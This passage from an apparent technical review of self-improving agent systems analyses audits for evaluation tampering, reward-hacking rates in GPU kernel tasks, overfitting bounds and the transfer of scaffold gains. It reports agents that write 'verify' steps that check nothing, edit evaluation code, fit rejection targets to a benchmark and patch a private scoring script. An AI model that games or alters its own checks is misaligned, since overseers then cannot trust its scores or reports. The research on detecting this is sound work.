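| Hyperagents | 73.6% | 0.94 | Evaluating (59%) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | Recording (30%) |
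| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | Running (41%) |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | Evaluating (38%) |

ADAS has the highest rate, although its meta agent writes only one function for each new agent and has no access to the scoring code. Its most common problems were in how agents ran. For instance, an agent might contain a step called "verify" that returns its input without checking anything. Despite this fault, the fixed benchmark would still score the agent's answers correctly.

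The rates are also hard to compare across systems, because an iteration that produces more code gives the auditor more to flag. AFlow's low rate could mean that its agents were less prone to tampering, its changes were smaller, or both. The Darwin Gödel Machine had more findings per iteration than ADAS but fewer flagged iterations, so its findings were concentrated in fewer iterations, perhaps those with large rewrites.

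### Evaluation edits in a system with a fixed evaluator

Luna reported 425 findings in Hyperagents, of which about 250 (59%) concerned evaluation. This is surprising because Hyperagents' evaluator and task data were fixed. Wang and colleagues leave further case studies to a supplement, but Hyperagents' design limits what these edits could have done.

Mintlify's *meta agent* quotes the meta agent's one-sentence instruction, which doesn't warn the agent against changing the evaluation folder. But the program undoes any changes to that folder, and according to Mintlify it also filters them out of the saved diff. Later generations inherit only the saved diffs, so they can't inherit these changes. Any evaluation edit they did inherit must have been elsewhere in the code.

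Some of the surviving edits may concern tools that the agents wrote to monitor themselves. The performance tracker, for example, compares the average of the last five scores with the average of the five before. A mistake in that calculation could mislead the next meta agent but would not change the official scores.

Other edits may look like changes to an evaluation because evaluating is the agent's job. Two of the tasks in Hyperagents are reviewing papers and grading mathematics solutions, so an agent that improves at them has to change how it judges. In one note, an agent describes new rules for reviewing papers, with explicit thresholds, a default of rejecting borderline papers, and a target of rejecting 55% to 65% of all papers. Choosing a threshold is part of the task, and the agent's verdicts are still scored against the same fixed labels. An auditor might still object to the target,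 since it fits the agent to the benchmark's mix of accepted and rejected papers and not to the quality of any particular paper.

If most of the 250 findings are of these kinds, they show that the agents wrote a lot of code for measuring and judging, as their tasks required. Some could be more serious, because the agent shares a container with the evaluation and could in principle alter the score report before the program copies it out. Readers can't tell how many edits were serious from the share of findings assigned to each function, especially since auditors were less accurate at naming functions than at finding tampering.

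### How many findings could be false alarms

Luna wrongly flagged 6.3% of the benign edits in the test, which seems low, but an iteration usually contains more than one edit. If an iteration has $n$ innocent edits and each has the same independent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

$$1-(1-0.063)^n$$

If each iteration contained ten innocent edits, an auditor with Luna's error rate would flag 48% of iterations in a system that never tampered with anything. With twenty innocent edits per iteration, it would flag about 73%, close to the 73.6% that Luna reported for Hyperagents.

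The auditor also misses some harmful edits, which pushes the reported rate the other way. Suppose a share $\pi$ of iterations contains exactly one harmful edit, which Luna finds 74.9% of the time, and every iteration also has $n$ innocent edits. The share of iterations that it flags is then

$$P = 1-(1-0.063)^n\,(1-0.749\,\pi)$$

Solving this for $\pi$ gives an estimate of how many iterations really contained tampering.

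| Innocent edits per iteration | Hyperagents (73.6% flagged) | Darwin Gödel Machine (63.1% flagged) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 85% | 65% |
| 10 | 66% | 39% |
| 15 | 40% | 3% |
| 20 | 4% | No possible value |

The rate reported for Hyperagents could mean tampering in most iterations or in hardly any, depending on how many separate edits each iteration contains. The last row has no possible value for the Darwin Gödel Machine because false alarms alone would exceed its reported rate. For AFlow, false alarms would exceed the reported rate with as few as four edits per iteration that don't tamper, so its iterations must have contained few edits, or Luna must have raised fewer false alarms on them than it did in the test.

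These estimates of real tampering may be too low because they depend on some doubtful assumptions. Luna read each iteration in a single call, so its errors within an iteration were probably related. For example, if it misidentified a file's purpose, it might flag several edits to that file, which would concentrate the false alarms in fewer iterations than the formula predicts. The benign edits in the test were also counterparts of harmful ones, so they may look more suspicious than the ordinary edits in a real run.

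They could also be too high, because Wang and colleagues calculated the 6.3% only from the benign edits they had inserted. If Luna wrongly flagged a line in the surrounding code, that did not count as a false alarm in the test, but it would count as a finding in a real run.

Wang and colleagues knew that performance on inserted edits might not carry over to natural ones, so they checked a sample of Luna's findings by hand. This check can show how many alarms were justified, but not how many harmful edits the auditor missed. The published rates use the auditor's own counts, without adjusting for false alarms or missed edits.

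In the audit, a model that finds three quarters of known cases flagged hundreds of possible ones. This is good evidence that questionable edits are common enough to be worth looking for, but weak evidence for any particular rate.

### Whether the findings accumulate

Wang and colleagues also traced the ancestors of the best agent in each run and counted the findings still active in its line of descent. The final best agents averaged 5.2 active findings in Hyperagents and 3.5 in the Darwin Gödel Machine, compared with 1.0 in ScientistOne and 0.3 in AFlow. Wang and colleagues could not trace lineages in ADAS because its published records do not show which agent came from which.

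In the two systems with the most findings, some edits from the first ten iterations remained after 80 to 100 iterations. The systems with few findings ran for at most 20 iterations, and some of AFlow's final agents had none.

A child inherits its parent's code, so findings add up unless a later edit removes them. An average of 5.2 findings could therefore arise even if the search did not prefer agents that tampered. At the average rate of 0.94 per iteration, Hyperagents would reach 5.2 in five or six generations. The Darwin Gödel Machine would reach 3.5 in three generations. To show that tampering helped agents to win, researchers would have to compare the number of findings per generation in the winning lines with the number in the lines that died out. If the winning lines had fewer, selection would be working against tampering even while the total rose.

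False alarms accumulate in the same way. If each iteration had ten innocent edits, Luna would raise an average of 0.63 false alarms per iteration, and after eight generations an agent would have about five findings without any tampering.

The persistence of early edits still matters for real tampering. In a search that builds on its own earlier versions, a harmful edit in the fifth iteration can reach far more descendants than one in the ninetieth. It is also harder to remove once other code depends on it. Checking the early iterations carefully is therefore worthwhile, since auditing the first ten takes a tenth of the work of auditing a hundred.

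### A system in which reward hacking fell

Tampering need not increase as a system improves itself. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, AIDE², in which reward hacking became less common. AIDE² improves research agents, which repeatedly edit code to raise a measurable score, such as the accuracy of a machine-learning model.

AIDE² separates the score an agent can see from the score that decides whether the agent survives. On each task, the agent tries many solutions and sees a public score for each. It then chooses one, which the system scores on private data. The agent's grade is the average of these private scores across all tasks.

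A second agent reads the earlier versions and their grades, then proposes a rewrite of the best one. A fixed rule keeps the version with the highest grade. Every version gets the same dollar budget for each task, covering both model calls and running its solutions, so no version can earn a higher grade by spending more.

Srikanth and colleagues ran this process for eight days and produced 99 rewrites. The system accepted seven. Over three runs, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade beat the current best agent on the public scores but not the private ones. A search that used the public scores would have preferred them. Some of these differences were probably chance, because grades vary from run to run, but the private data at least prevented the system from rewarding gains that appeared only in the public scores.

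Srikanth and colleagues measured reward hacking by having the agent speed up GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on a graphics chip. The search had not used this type of task. The agent could see how fast each kernel ran by itself. The researchers then put the kernel into a program that trains a neural network and measured the speed again. They counted a case as reward hacking if the kernel was more than 2% faster by itself, but either lost more than half of that gain during training or crashed.

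They tested 38 combinations of a kernel and a training program, with three runs for each. The percentages correspond to the following numbers of cases:

| Agent | Reward hacking | Cases out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 55% | 21 |
| Best agent after step 47 | 39% | 15 |
| Final agent, from step 85 | 32% | 12 |
| Agent designed by people | 39% | 15 |

The fall from 21 cases to 12 is a difference of 24 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 22 points either way if the cases are independent. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but it can't be ruled out. The final agent's lead over the human design is only three cases, which could easily be chance. All three versions also come from one line of descent, so another run might show a different trend.

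The definition does not require any attempt to deceive, so a kernel that is fast on one input size and slow on another would count as a hack even if the agent had failed to foresee the problem. An agent that never made a kernel faster would have a rate of zero, because only apparent gains can count as hacks. The rate is therefore most informative alongside the real speedups.

### Why it may have fallen

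Srikanth and colleagues say the loop never explicitly optimized for the reduction. This is true of kernels, but the private grade rewards a closely related skill. An agent gets a high grade only if its improvements on the public score carry over to unseen data, and the kernel test checks whether improvements in an isolated measurement carry over to real use.

One change in the final agent fits this explanation well. Every request for code includes a notice that private data will determine the model's score and an instruction to prefer solutions that generalize. Srikanth and colleagues think such changes may have reduced the hacking, but they did not test which one was responsible. If the instruction was the main cause, people could get much of the benefit by adding a sentence to the prompt, without eight days of search.

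The system could still affect the grading to some extent. One task had a faulty scoring script that crashed on all its test cases whenever a single one failed. The final agent contains a small patch that prevents this. Srikanth and colleagues present the patch as an example of the system repairing a broken evaluation that it could have exploited.

The repair is welcome, but it changed how the private scoring behaved, and it came from a rewrite of the agent. It could have raised the agent's grade on that task without improving its research, because one failed case no longer made it lose credit for all the others. The new grades would then not be fully comparable with the old ones. Depending on how the patch worked, an agent that could prevent a crash in the scoring might also be able to affect it in less helpful ways. It would be safer to let the agent report the fault, so that people could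 correct the script and regrade the earlier versions.

### How both findings can be true

Wang and colleagues looked for breaches in the harness code, whether or not they affected the results, while Srikanth and colleagues measured whether an agent's solutions to new tasks were as good as they seemed. An agent could therefore do badly on the first test and well on the second. For example, Luna might flag the patch to the scoring script as an unauthorized change to the evaluation, but the kernel test would not detect it.

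The systems also differ in ways that could lead to different behaviour. AIDE² uses private data to choose its agents. In Hyperagents, the meta agent can read the results that determine which agents become parents, although it never sees the final test tasks. In the main AIDE² run, a fixed, human-designed agent made all the rewrites, so a faulty tracker or misleading note in one version could not directly influence how the next one was made. In Hyperagents, each agent rewrites itself.

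AIDE² also kept far fewer changes. Its final agent came from seven accepted rewrites, each of which had to raise the private grade, whereas Hyperagents can build on versions that score lower than their parents. A strict rule gives harmful edits less opportunity to accumulate, but it can't rule them out. Seven rewrites would still contain between six and seven findings at the rate Luna reported for Hyperagents, which was 0.94 per iteration.

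Applying both methods to the same line of agents would show how far they agree. Researchers could audit each accepted rewrite, then undo the flagged edits one at a time and measure the effect on private tasks. An edit that raises the public score but not the private one would be a strong sign of reward hacking. An edit that changes neither score may still be a problem for record-keeping, but it does not explain the agent's success.

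Srikanth and colleagues ran a small test of this kind on another of the final agent's safeguards, a rule meant to stop the agent from choosing a solution with a lucky high score. The rule penalized solutions whose scores were far from the median of the best candidates. When they replayed it on the records of past runs, they found that it had never changed the agent's choice, because the penalty left the candidates in the same order. Someone who read only the code could have thought the rule worked.

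## Whether a higher score on fixed tasks means a better system

AIDE² grades its agents on private data because an agent can improve on the tasks it practises on without improving on any others, which researchers call overfitting. This can happen even if the scorer is correct and the system cannot alter it. Suppose three of the 60 programs in the bug-repair example fail because of the same misspelled file name. A scaffold that always checks for that name first scores five percentage points higher on the sample but does no better on other programs.

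### How many tasks a guarantee would need

Zelikman and colleagues prove a limit on how far STOP's meta-utility can mislead. Let $\hat{u}(I)$ be the meta-utility of improver $I$ on a collection of $n$ tasks, and $\bar{u}(I)$ its average score over all the tasks that could have been in the collection, which is what people really want to know. If the tasks are independent draws from the same source and all scores lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every improver of at most $l$ characters satisfies

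$$|\hat{u}(I)-\bar{u}(I)| < \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{l\,\ln|\Sigma| + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the alphabet used to write programs, $|\Sigma|$ is its number of characters, and $\delta$ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails.

The proof starts with one program, fixed before anyone draws the tasks. Its scores are then independent numbers between 0 and 1, and a standard result called a Chernoff bound limits the chance that their average is far off:

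$$\Pr\big[\,|\hat{u}(I)-\bar{u}(I)| \ge \varepsilon\,\big] \le 2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

A search picks a program because that program scored well, so the guarantee has to cover every program the search might have picked. There are fewer than $|\Sigma|^{l+1}$ programs of at most $l$ characters, and the chance that at least one has a large error is no more than the sum of their separate chances. With the formula for $\varepsilon$, each chance is at most $2\delta^2|\Sigma|^{-2l}$, which keeps the sum below $\delta$. The exponent of $|\Sigma|$ has the wrong sign in the printed proof, but the result is correct.

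For an improver of 1,000 characters, an alphabet of 128 and $\delta = 0.05$, five tasks give

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1000 \times 4.852 + 2.996}{5}} \approx 31$$

Two scores between 0 and 1 cannot differ by more than 1, so this guarantee adds no information. Reducing $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 would take about 485,500 tasks, and an improver ten times as long would need about ten times as many. The five tasks in STOP's main experiment were also copies of a single task, noisy parity, so even a tight bound would have applied only to that task.

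The bound describes the worst case and does not show that STOP overfits. It is weak because it has to hold for every possible program. If a team finishes its search and then draws fresh tasks, the bound has to hold only for the winning program, so the inequality for a single program applies. In that case, 185 held-out tasks are enough for an error below 0.1 with 95% confidence.

### Progress in a search that improves nothing

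Chen and colleagues calculate how much progress a search would report if none of its changes helped. Their imaginary loop scores a starting version and $N$ proposals, and accepts a proposal whenever it beats the best score so far. All the versions are equally good, and their scores differ only by independent random errors. The $i$th version is then the best so far with probability $1/i$, so the expected number of accepted changes is

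$$\sum_{i=2}^{N+1}\frac{1}{i}$$

With 99 proposals, this comes to 4.2. AIDE² accepted seven of its 99 rewrites, so the number of accepted changes alone is weak evidence of progress.

If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected gain after 99 proposals is $2.51\sigma$. For a scaffold that repairs 60% of 60 programs, $\sigma$ is about 6.3 points, so the measured gain would be about 16 points, while the expected gain on new tasks would be zero.

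Real searches should do better than this because every version usually works on the same tasks. A hard task tends to lower every version's score, so part of the error is shared and cancels out when they are compared. The effect still appears in practice. Chen and colleagues cite a system called Athanor, whose developers retested 23 of its best candidates. For 19 of them, the first score was higher than the average of the later scores.

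### How well STOP's improver transfers

Zelikman and colleagues took one improver that had done well after four rounds of self-improvement on noisy parity and applied it unchanged to five other tasks.

| Task | Starting solution | Solutions from the seed improver | Solutions from the self-improved improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| String problem from a programming contest | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Quadratic assignment | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
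| 3-SAT | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Maxcut | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| Parity without noise | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

The self-improved version scored higher than the seed improver on all five tasks, but the margins varied widely. On 3-SAT, where a program has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of conditions, the score more than tripled. On quadratic assignment, where a program places facilities at locations to keep costs low, it rose by only 1.5 points. The seed improver had barely raised that score either, so GPT-4 may have been unable to generate good approaches to this problem, however an improver organized the search.

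Overfitting to noisy parity cannot explain these gains, but extra attempts could explain some of them. The seed sends the model a single request for several replies, whereas most of the search methods that GPT-4 generated send several requests. The transfer test leaves out the greedy improver from the main experiment, which also uses its whole budget and would have been a stricter baseline.

### How well the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents transfer

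In the Darwin Gödel Machine, parent agents study the logs of their own benchmark runs, so their changes could easily overfit to particular tasks. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested the best agents on a benchmark that the search had not used, and ran the SWE-bench agent with different language models.

| Test | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent evolved on SWE-bench, tested on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
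| Agent evolved on Polyglot, tested on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Agent evolved on SWE-bench, running on o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Agent evolved on SWE-bench, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

The first row is the best evidence in the table. The search on Polyglot produced an agent that solved 30.7% of that benchmark, and a search that did not use Polyglot produced one that scored within two points of it. Most of the second agent's improvements were evidently useful for programming in general. The transfer in the other direction is much weaker. On 200 tasks, the number Zhang and colleagues used for the tests with other models, a difference of 4.5 points could easily be due to chance.

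The improvement in the last row looks so large partly because the starting agent did so badly. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet it scored 19.0%, no better than with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which suggests that its two basic tools were limiting the newer model. Zhang and colleagues also ran a search on Python tasks alone, and its best agent did about as well in other programming languages as an agent evolved on all of them.

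These tests do not hold compute equal. Some evolved agents make several attempts at a problem, unlike the starting agent. A fair baseline would let the starting agent use as much compute on each task. Chen and colleagues found that only 37% of 90 studies of recursive self-improvement compared their system with an alternative on the same budget. They also found that 60% tested their system on tasks that were not used for selection. That 60% is probably too high, because an AI assistant classified most of the studies, and the figure was 45% in a sample that people checked.

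### Whether a search learns from its earlier designs

El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, tested whether Meta Agent Search builds on its earlier designs. They compared three versions of the search. The original shows the meta agent every earlier design. The second shows it only seven human-designed agents, so it makes each proposal without seeing its previous ones. The third shows it the seven best agents so far. They ran each version three times, chose the agent with the highest training score and tested it on separate questions.

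| Benchmark | Best human design | Sees all earlier agents | Sees only human designs | Sees the seven best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 64.8 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| School mathematics in several languages | 38.4 | 41.2 | 51.8 | 53.5 |
| Questions from many subjects | 62.8 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 65.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 30.0 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 28.5 |
| Average | 49.0 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 55.2 |

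Automated design beat human design on average, but the meta agent did better when it ignored its own earlier work than when it read all of it. Showing it only the best designs gave a lead of 60.3 to 60.0 on the training questions, which disappeared on the test questions. With three runs per search, a gap of less than a point is not evidence of a real difference. The ten-point gap in mathematics is stronger evidence, although those scores also varied by several points between runs.

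Repeated attempts can therefore account for much of what looks like cumulative learning in this system. The training scores also overstated how well the selected agents performed. On questions from many subjects, these agents averaged 75% to 77% in training and 66% to 68% on the test.

El and colleagues also asked when automated design pays for itself. The new agents cost more per question than the human designs, on top of the cost of finding them. Their cost per correct answer fell below that of the best human design on only two tasks, reading comprehension and questions from many subjects. This happened after about 15,000 questions, and only when the meta agent ignored its earlier designs. In all other cases, the new agents never became cheaper per correct answer, however many questions they handled.

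### Spending the same compute on more attempts

If repetition explains much of the gain, a system might do just as well by keeping its old scaffold and trying each task again. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, using Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. They gave every method five attempts per task and averaged the results over Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. In one setting, the methods had no access to the tests. In the other, they could use the tests as feedback, and a task counted as solved if any of the five attempts passed.

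| Use of the five attempts | Without tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt only, for reference | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Each attempt builds on the one before | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| Revise one scaffold for all tasks | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| Revise the scaffold separately for each task | 71.8 | 85.6 |

Without tests, revising a shared scaffold was slightly worse than leaving it unchanged, and GPT-5.4's score fell from 75.3 to 69.7. With tests, revision raised the score by more than eleven points but still came last among the methods that used all five attempts. Nearly all of that rise came from having five attempts, since on a single attempt the revised scaffold scored 69.7, about two points above the original.

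This comparison could undervalue a scaffold if its gains carry over to later tasks, because a team pays for the scaffold once, while extra attempts cost the same each time. In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues evolved a scaffold on 45 of the tasks, used ten more to choose the best version and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score on those 34 tasks was 63.2 both before and after the scaffold evolved.

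Wang and colleagues attribute this to severe overfitting, but that explanation does not fit their numbers very well. The evolved scaffold had gained only two points even on the tasks it had practised on, so it had little gain to lose. A simpler explanation is that the search found almost no improvement. It ran for only five rounds, compared with 80 in the Darwin Gödel Machine. The test also had only 34 tasks, each worth about three points, so it could have missed a modest gain. Wang and colleagues also suggest that a command line and a short prompt may already be enough for most of the tasks these models can solve.

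### Gains that survive

Wang and colleagues found that letting agents rewrite their memory, skills and tools during a game produced large gains at equal compute in games that are hard for current models. They tested this on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover, scored by how efficiently an agent plays compared with people. With a limit of 2,000 actions, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.3 with a good fixed scaffold and 77.5 when it could also make these changes. GPT-5.6 Terra rose from 21.1 to 38.2. The gains were smaller in five simulation games from the EdgeBench benchmark, where Opus rose from 48.3 to 54.7 and GPT-5.4 from 45.9 to 49.8.

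Extra attempts cannot explain these results, since both sides had the same budget. But each scaffold adapted to one game and was scored on that same game, so the experiment does not test whether the changes would help anywhere else.

Other studies report gains on new tasks. *Self-Harness* (2026) reports higher pass rates for three models on three benchmarks each, both on the tasks that guided the changes and on a separate set. The largest gain was GLM-5's, from 44.4% to 85.0% on the AppWorld benchmark. The separate tasks were not entirely held out, because the system rejected changes that lowered the score on either set. That rule could produce small false gains, but it is very unlikely to produce one of 40 points.

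Chen and colleagues collect several cases in which part of a gain carried over to new tasks. In *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents rose from 50.8% to 93.2% on the 60 Polyglot tasks used in the search. The same scaffold gained 10.0 and 13.3 points on two versions of SWE-bench that were not used in the search. These are solid gains, about a quarter to a third of the gain on Polyglot, though points on different benchmarks are not strictly comparable. A scaffold from the Huxley-Gödel Machine lost 3.4 points on one of the two SWE-bench versions. In a different project, RRSI, the search without safeguards against overfitting reached the highest score on its own tasks, 92.8, but stayed within a point of the original scaffold on unfamiliar tasks.

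Part of the disagreement between these studies may come from the models. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, measured how much different models gained when another model kept updating their scaffold. They scored each task before its outcome could influence the scaffold, so no agent benefited from having seen a task. On SWE-bench, the results were:

| Model solving the tasks | Score without updates | Largest gain from updates, in points |
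|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6% | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7% | 19.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2% | 15.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% | 2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2% | 2.6 |

Mid-strength models gained the most. The strongest already solved most of what they could, and the weakest often didn't use the help. On another benchmark, Qwen3-32B opened at least one of the instruction files in its scaffold in only 25% of its runs, compared with 96% for Opus. Each gain in the table is the largest of three, one from each model that wrote updates, so the gains of two or three points may be luck.

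This pattern would explain why Wang and colleagues saw no benefit for strong models on Terminal-Bench, where those models already scored well, but a large benefit in games that left more room for improvement. It also means that a gain measured with one model poorly predicts the gain with a stronger model.

### Whether a better solver is a better improver

Even a real gain on new tasks shows only that a system has become better at solving tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine and STOP both rely on a link between skill at solving tasks and skill at making improvements.

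Lin and colleagues tested the link across models by reversing their experiment, keeping three models as solvers while seven took turns writing the updates. The seven differed widely in how well they solved the tasks, but the best and worst improvers were at most 3.1 points apart on any benchmark. On SWE-bench, the most useful updates came from Qwen3-235B, which solved only 20.7% of the tasks, while Opus solved 74.2%. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, wrote the most useful updates on a benchmark of practical skills.

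One of their examples suggests why. An Opus agent kept failing a data-processing task because it did not filter out certain events. Qwen3.5-9B and Opus each wrote instructions with practically the same steps, and the agent succeeded with either set. Writing down a missed step takes less skill than doing the whole job. However, the updates in this study were mostly instructions and notes. Redesigning an agent's tools or control code might reveal larger differences between the models.

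Evidence about versions of a coding agent bears more directly on what the Darwin Gödel Machine assumes. Wang and colleagues found that an agent's own score was a poor guide to how well its descendants would do, so they built the Huxley-Gödel Machine to select agents by their descendants' results. They also show that, under certain assumptions, perfect knowledge of the descendants' scores would be enough to imitate Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. In practice, a search has to estimate those scores from the few descendants it has tested.

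Good descendants can also come from a starting system that was easy to improve. Chen and colleagues give an example with two systems that both score zero. Any improver would raise the first by 0.1 and the second by 0.8, perhaps because the second's only fault is that it gives its answers in the wrong format. If an early improver works on the first system and a later one on the second, the later improver will look eight times as good, although both are equally skilled. In a system that rewrites itself, the improver and the code it works on change together, so more runs of the same kind cannot separate their effects.

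Researchers can test whether an improver has become better by giving an early and a late version the same starting system and budget, then comparing what they produce. Chen and colleagues found that four of 26 studies claiming a better improver do this. One is STOP, where the result was mixed and depended on the model. In another, MetaRSI, the original improver raised a system's score by 4.9 points and the updated one by 7.2.

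Zhang and colleagues likewise conclude that hyperagents get better at improving, and their trial with experienced meta agents on a new task supports this, at least for the early rounds. A similar comparison for AIDE² was less encouraging. Its developers had an agent discovered by their search rewrite other agents, and compared it with the human-designed agent in the same role. After three runs each, the discovered agent's line of rewritten agents had reached 0.780 and the human-designed agent's line 0.782.
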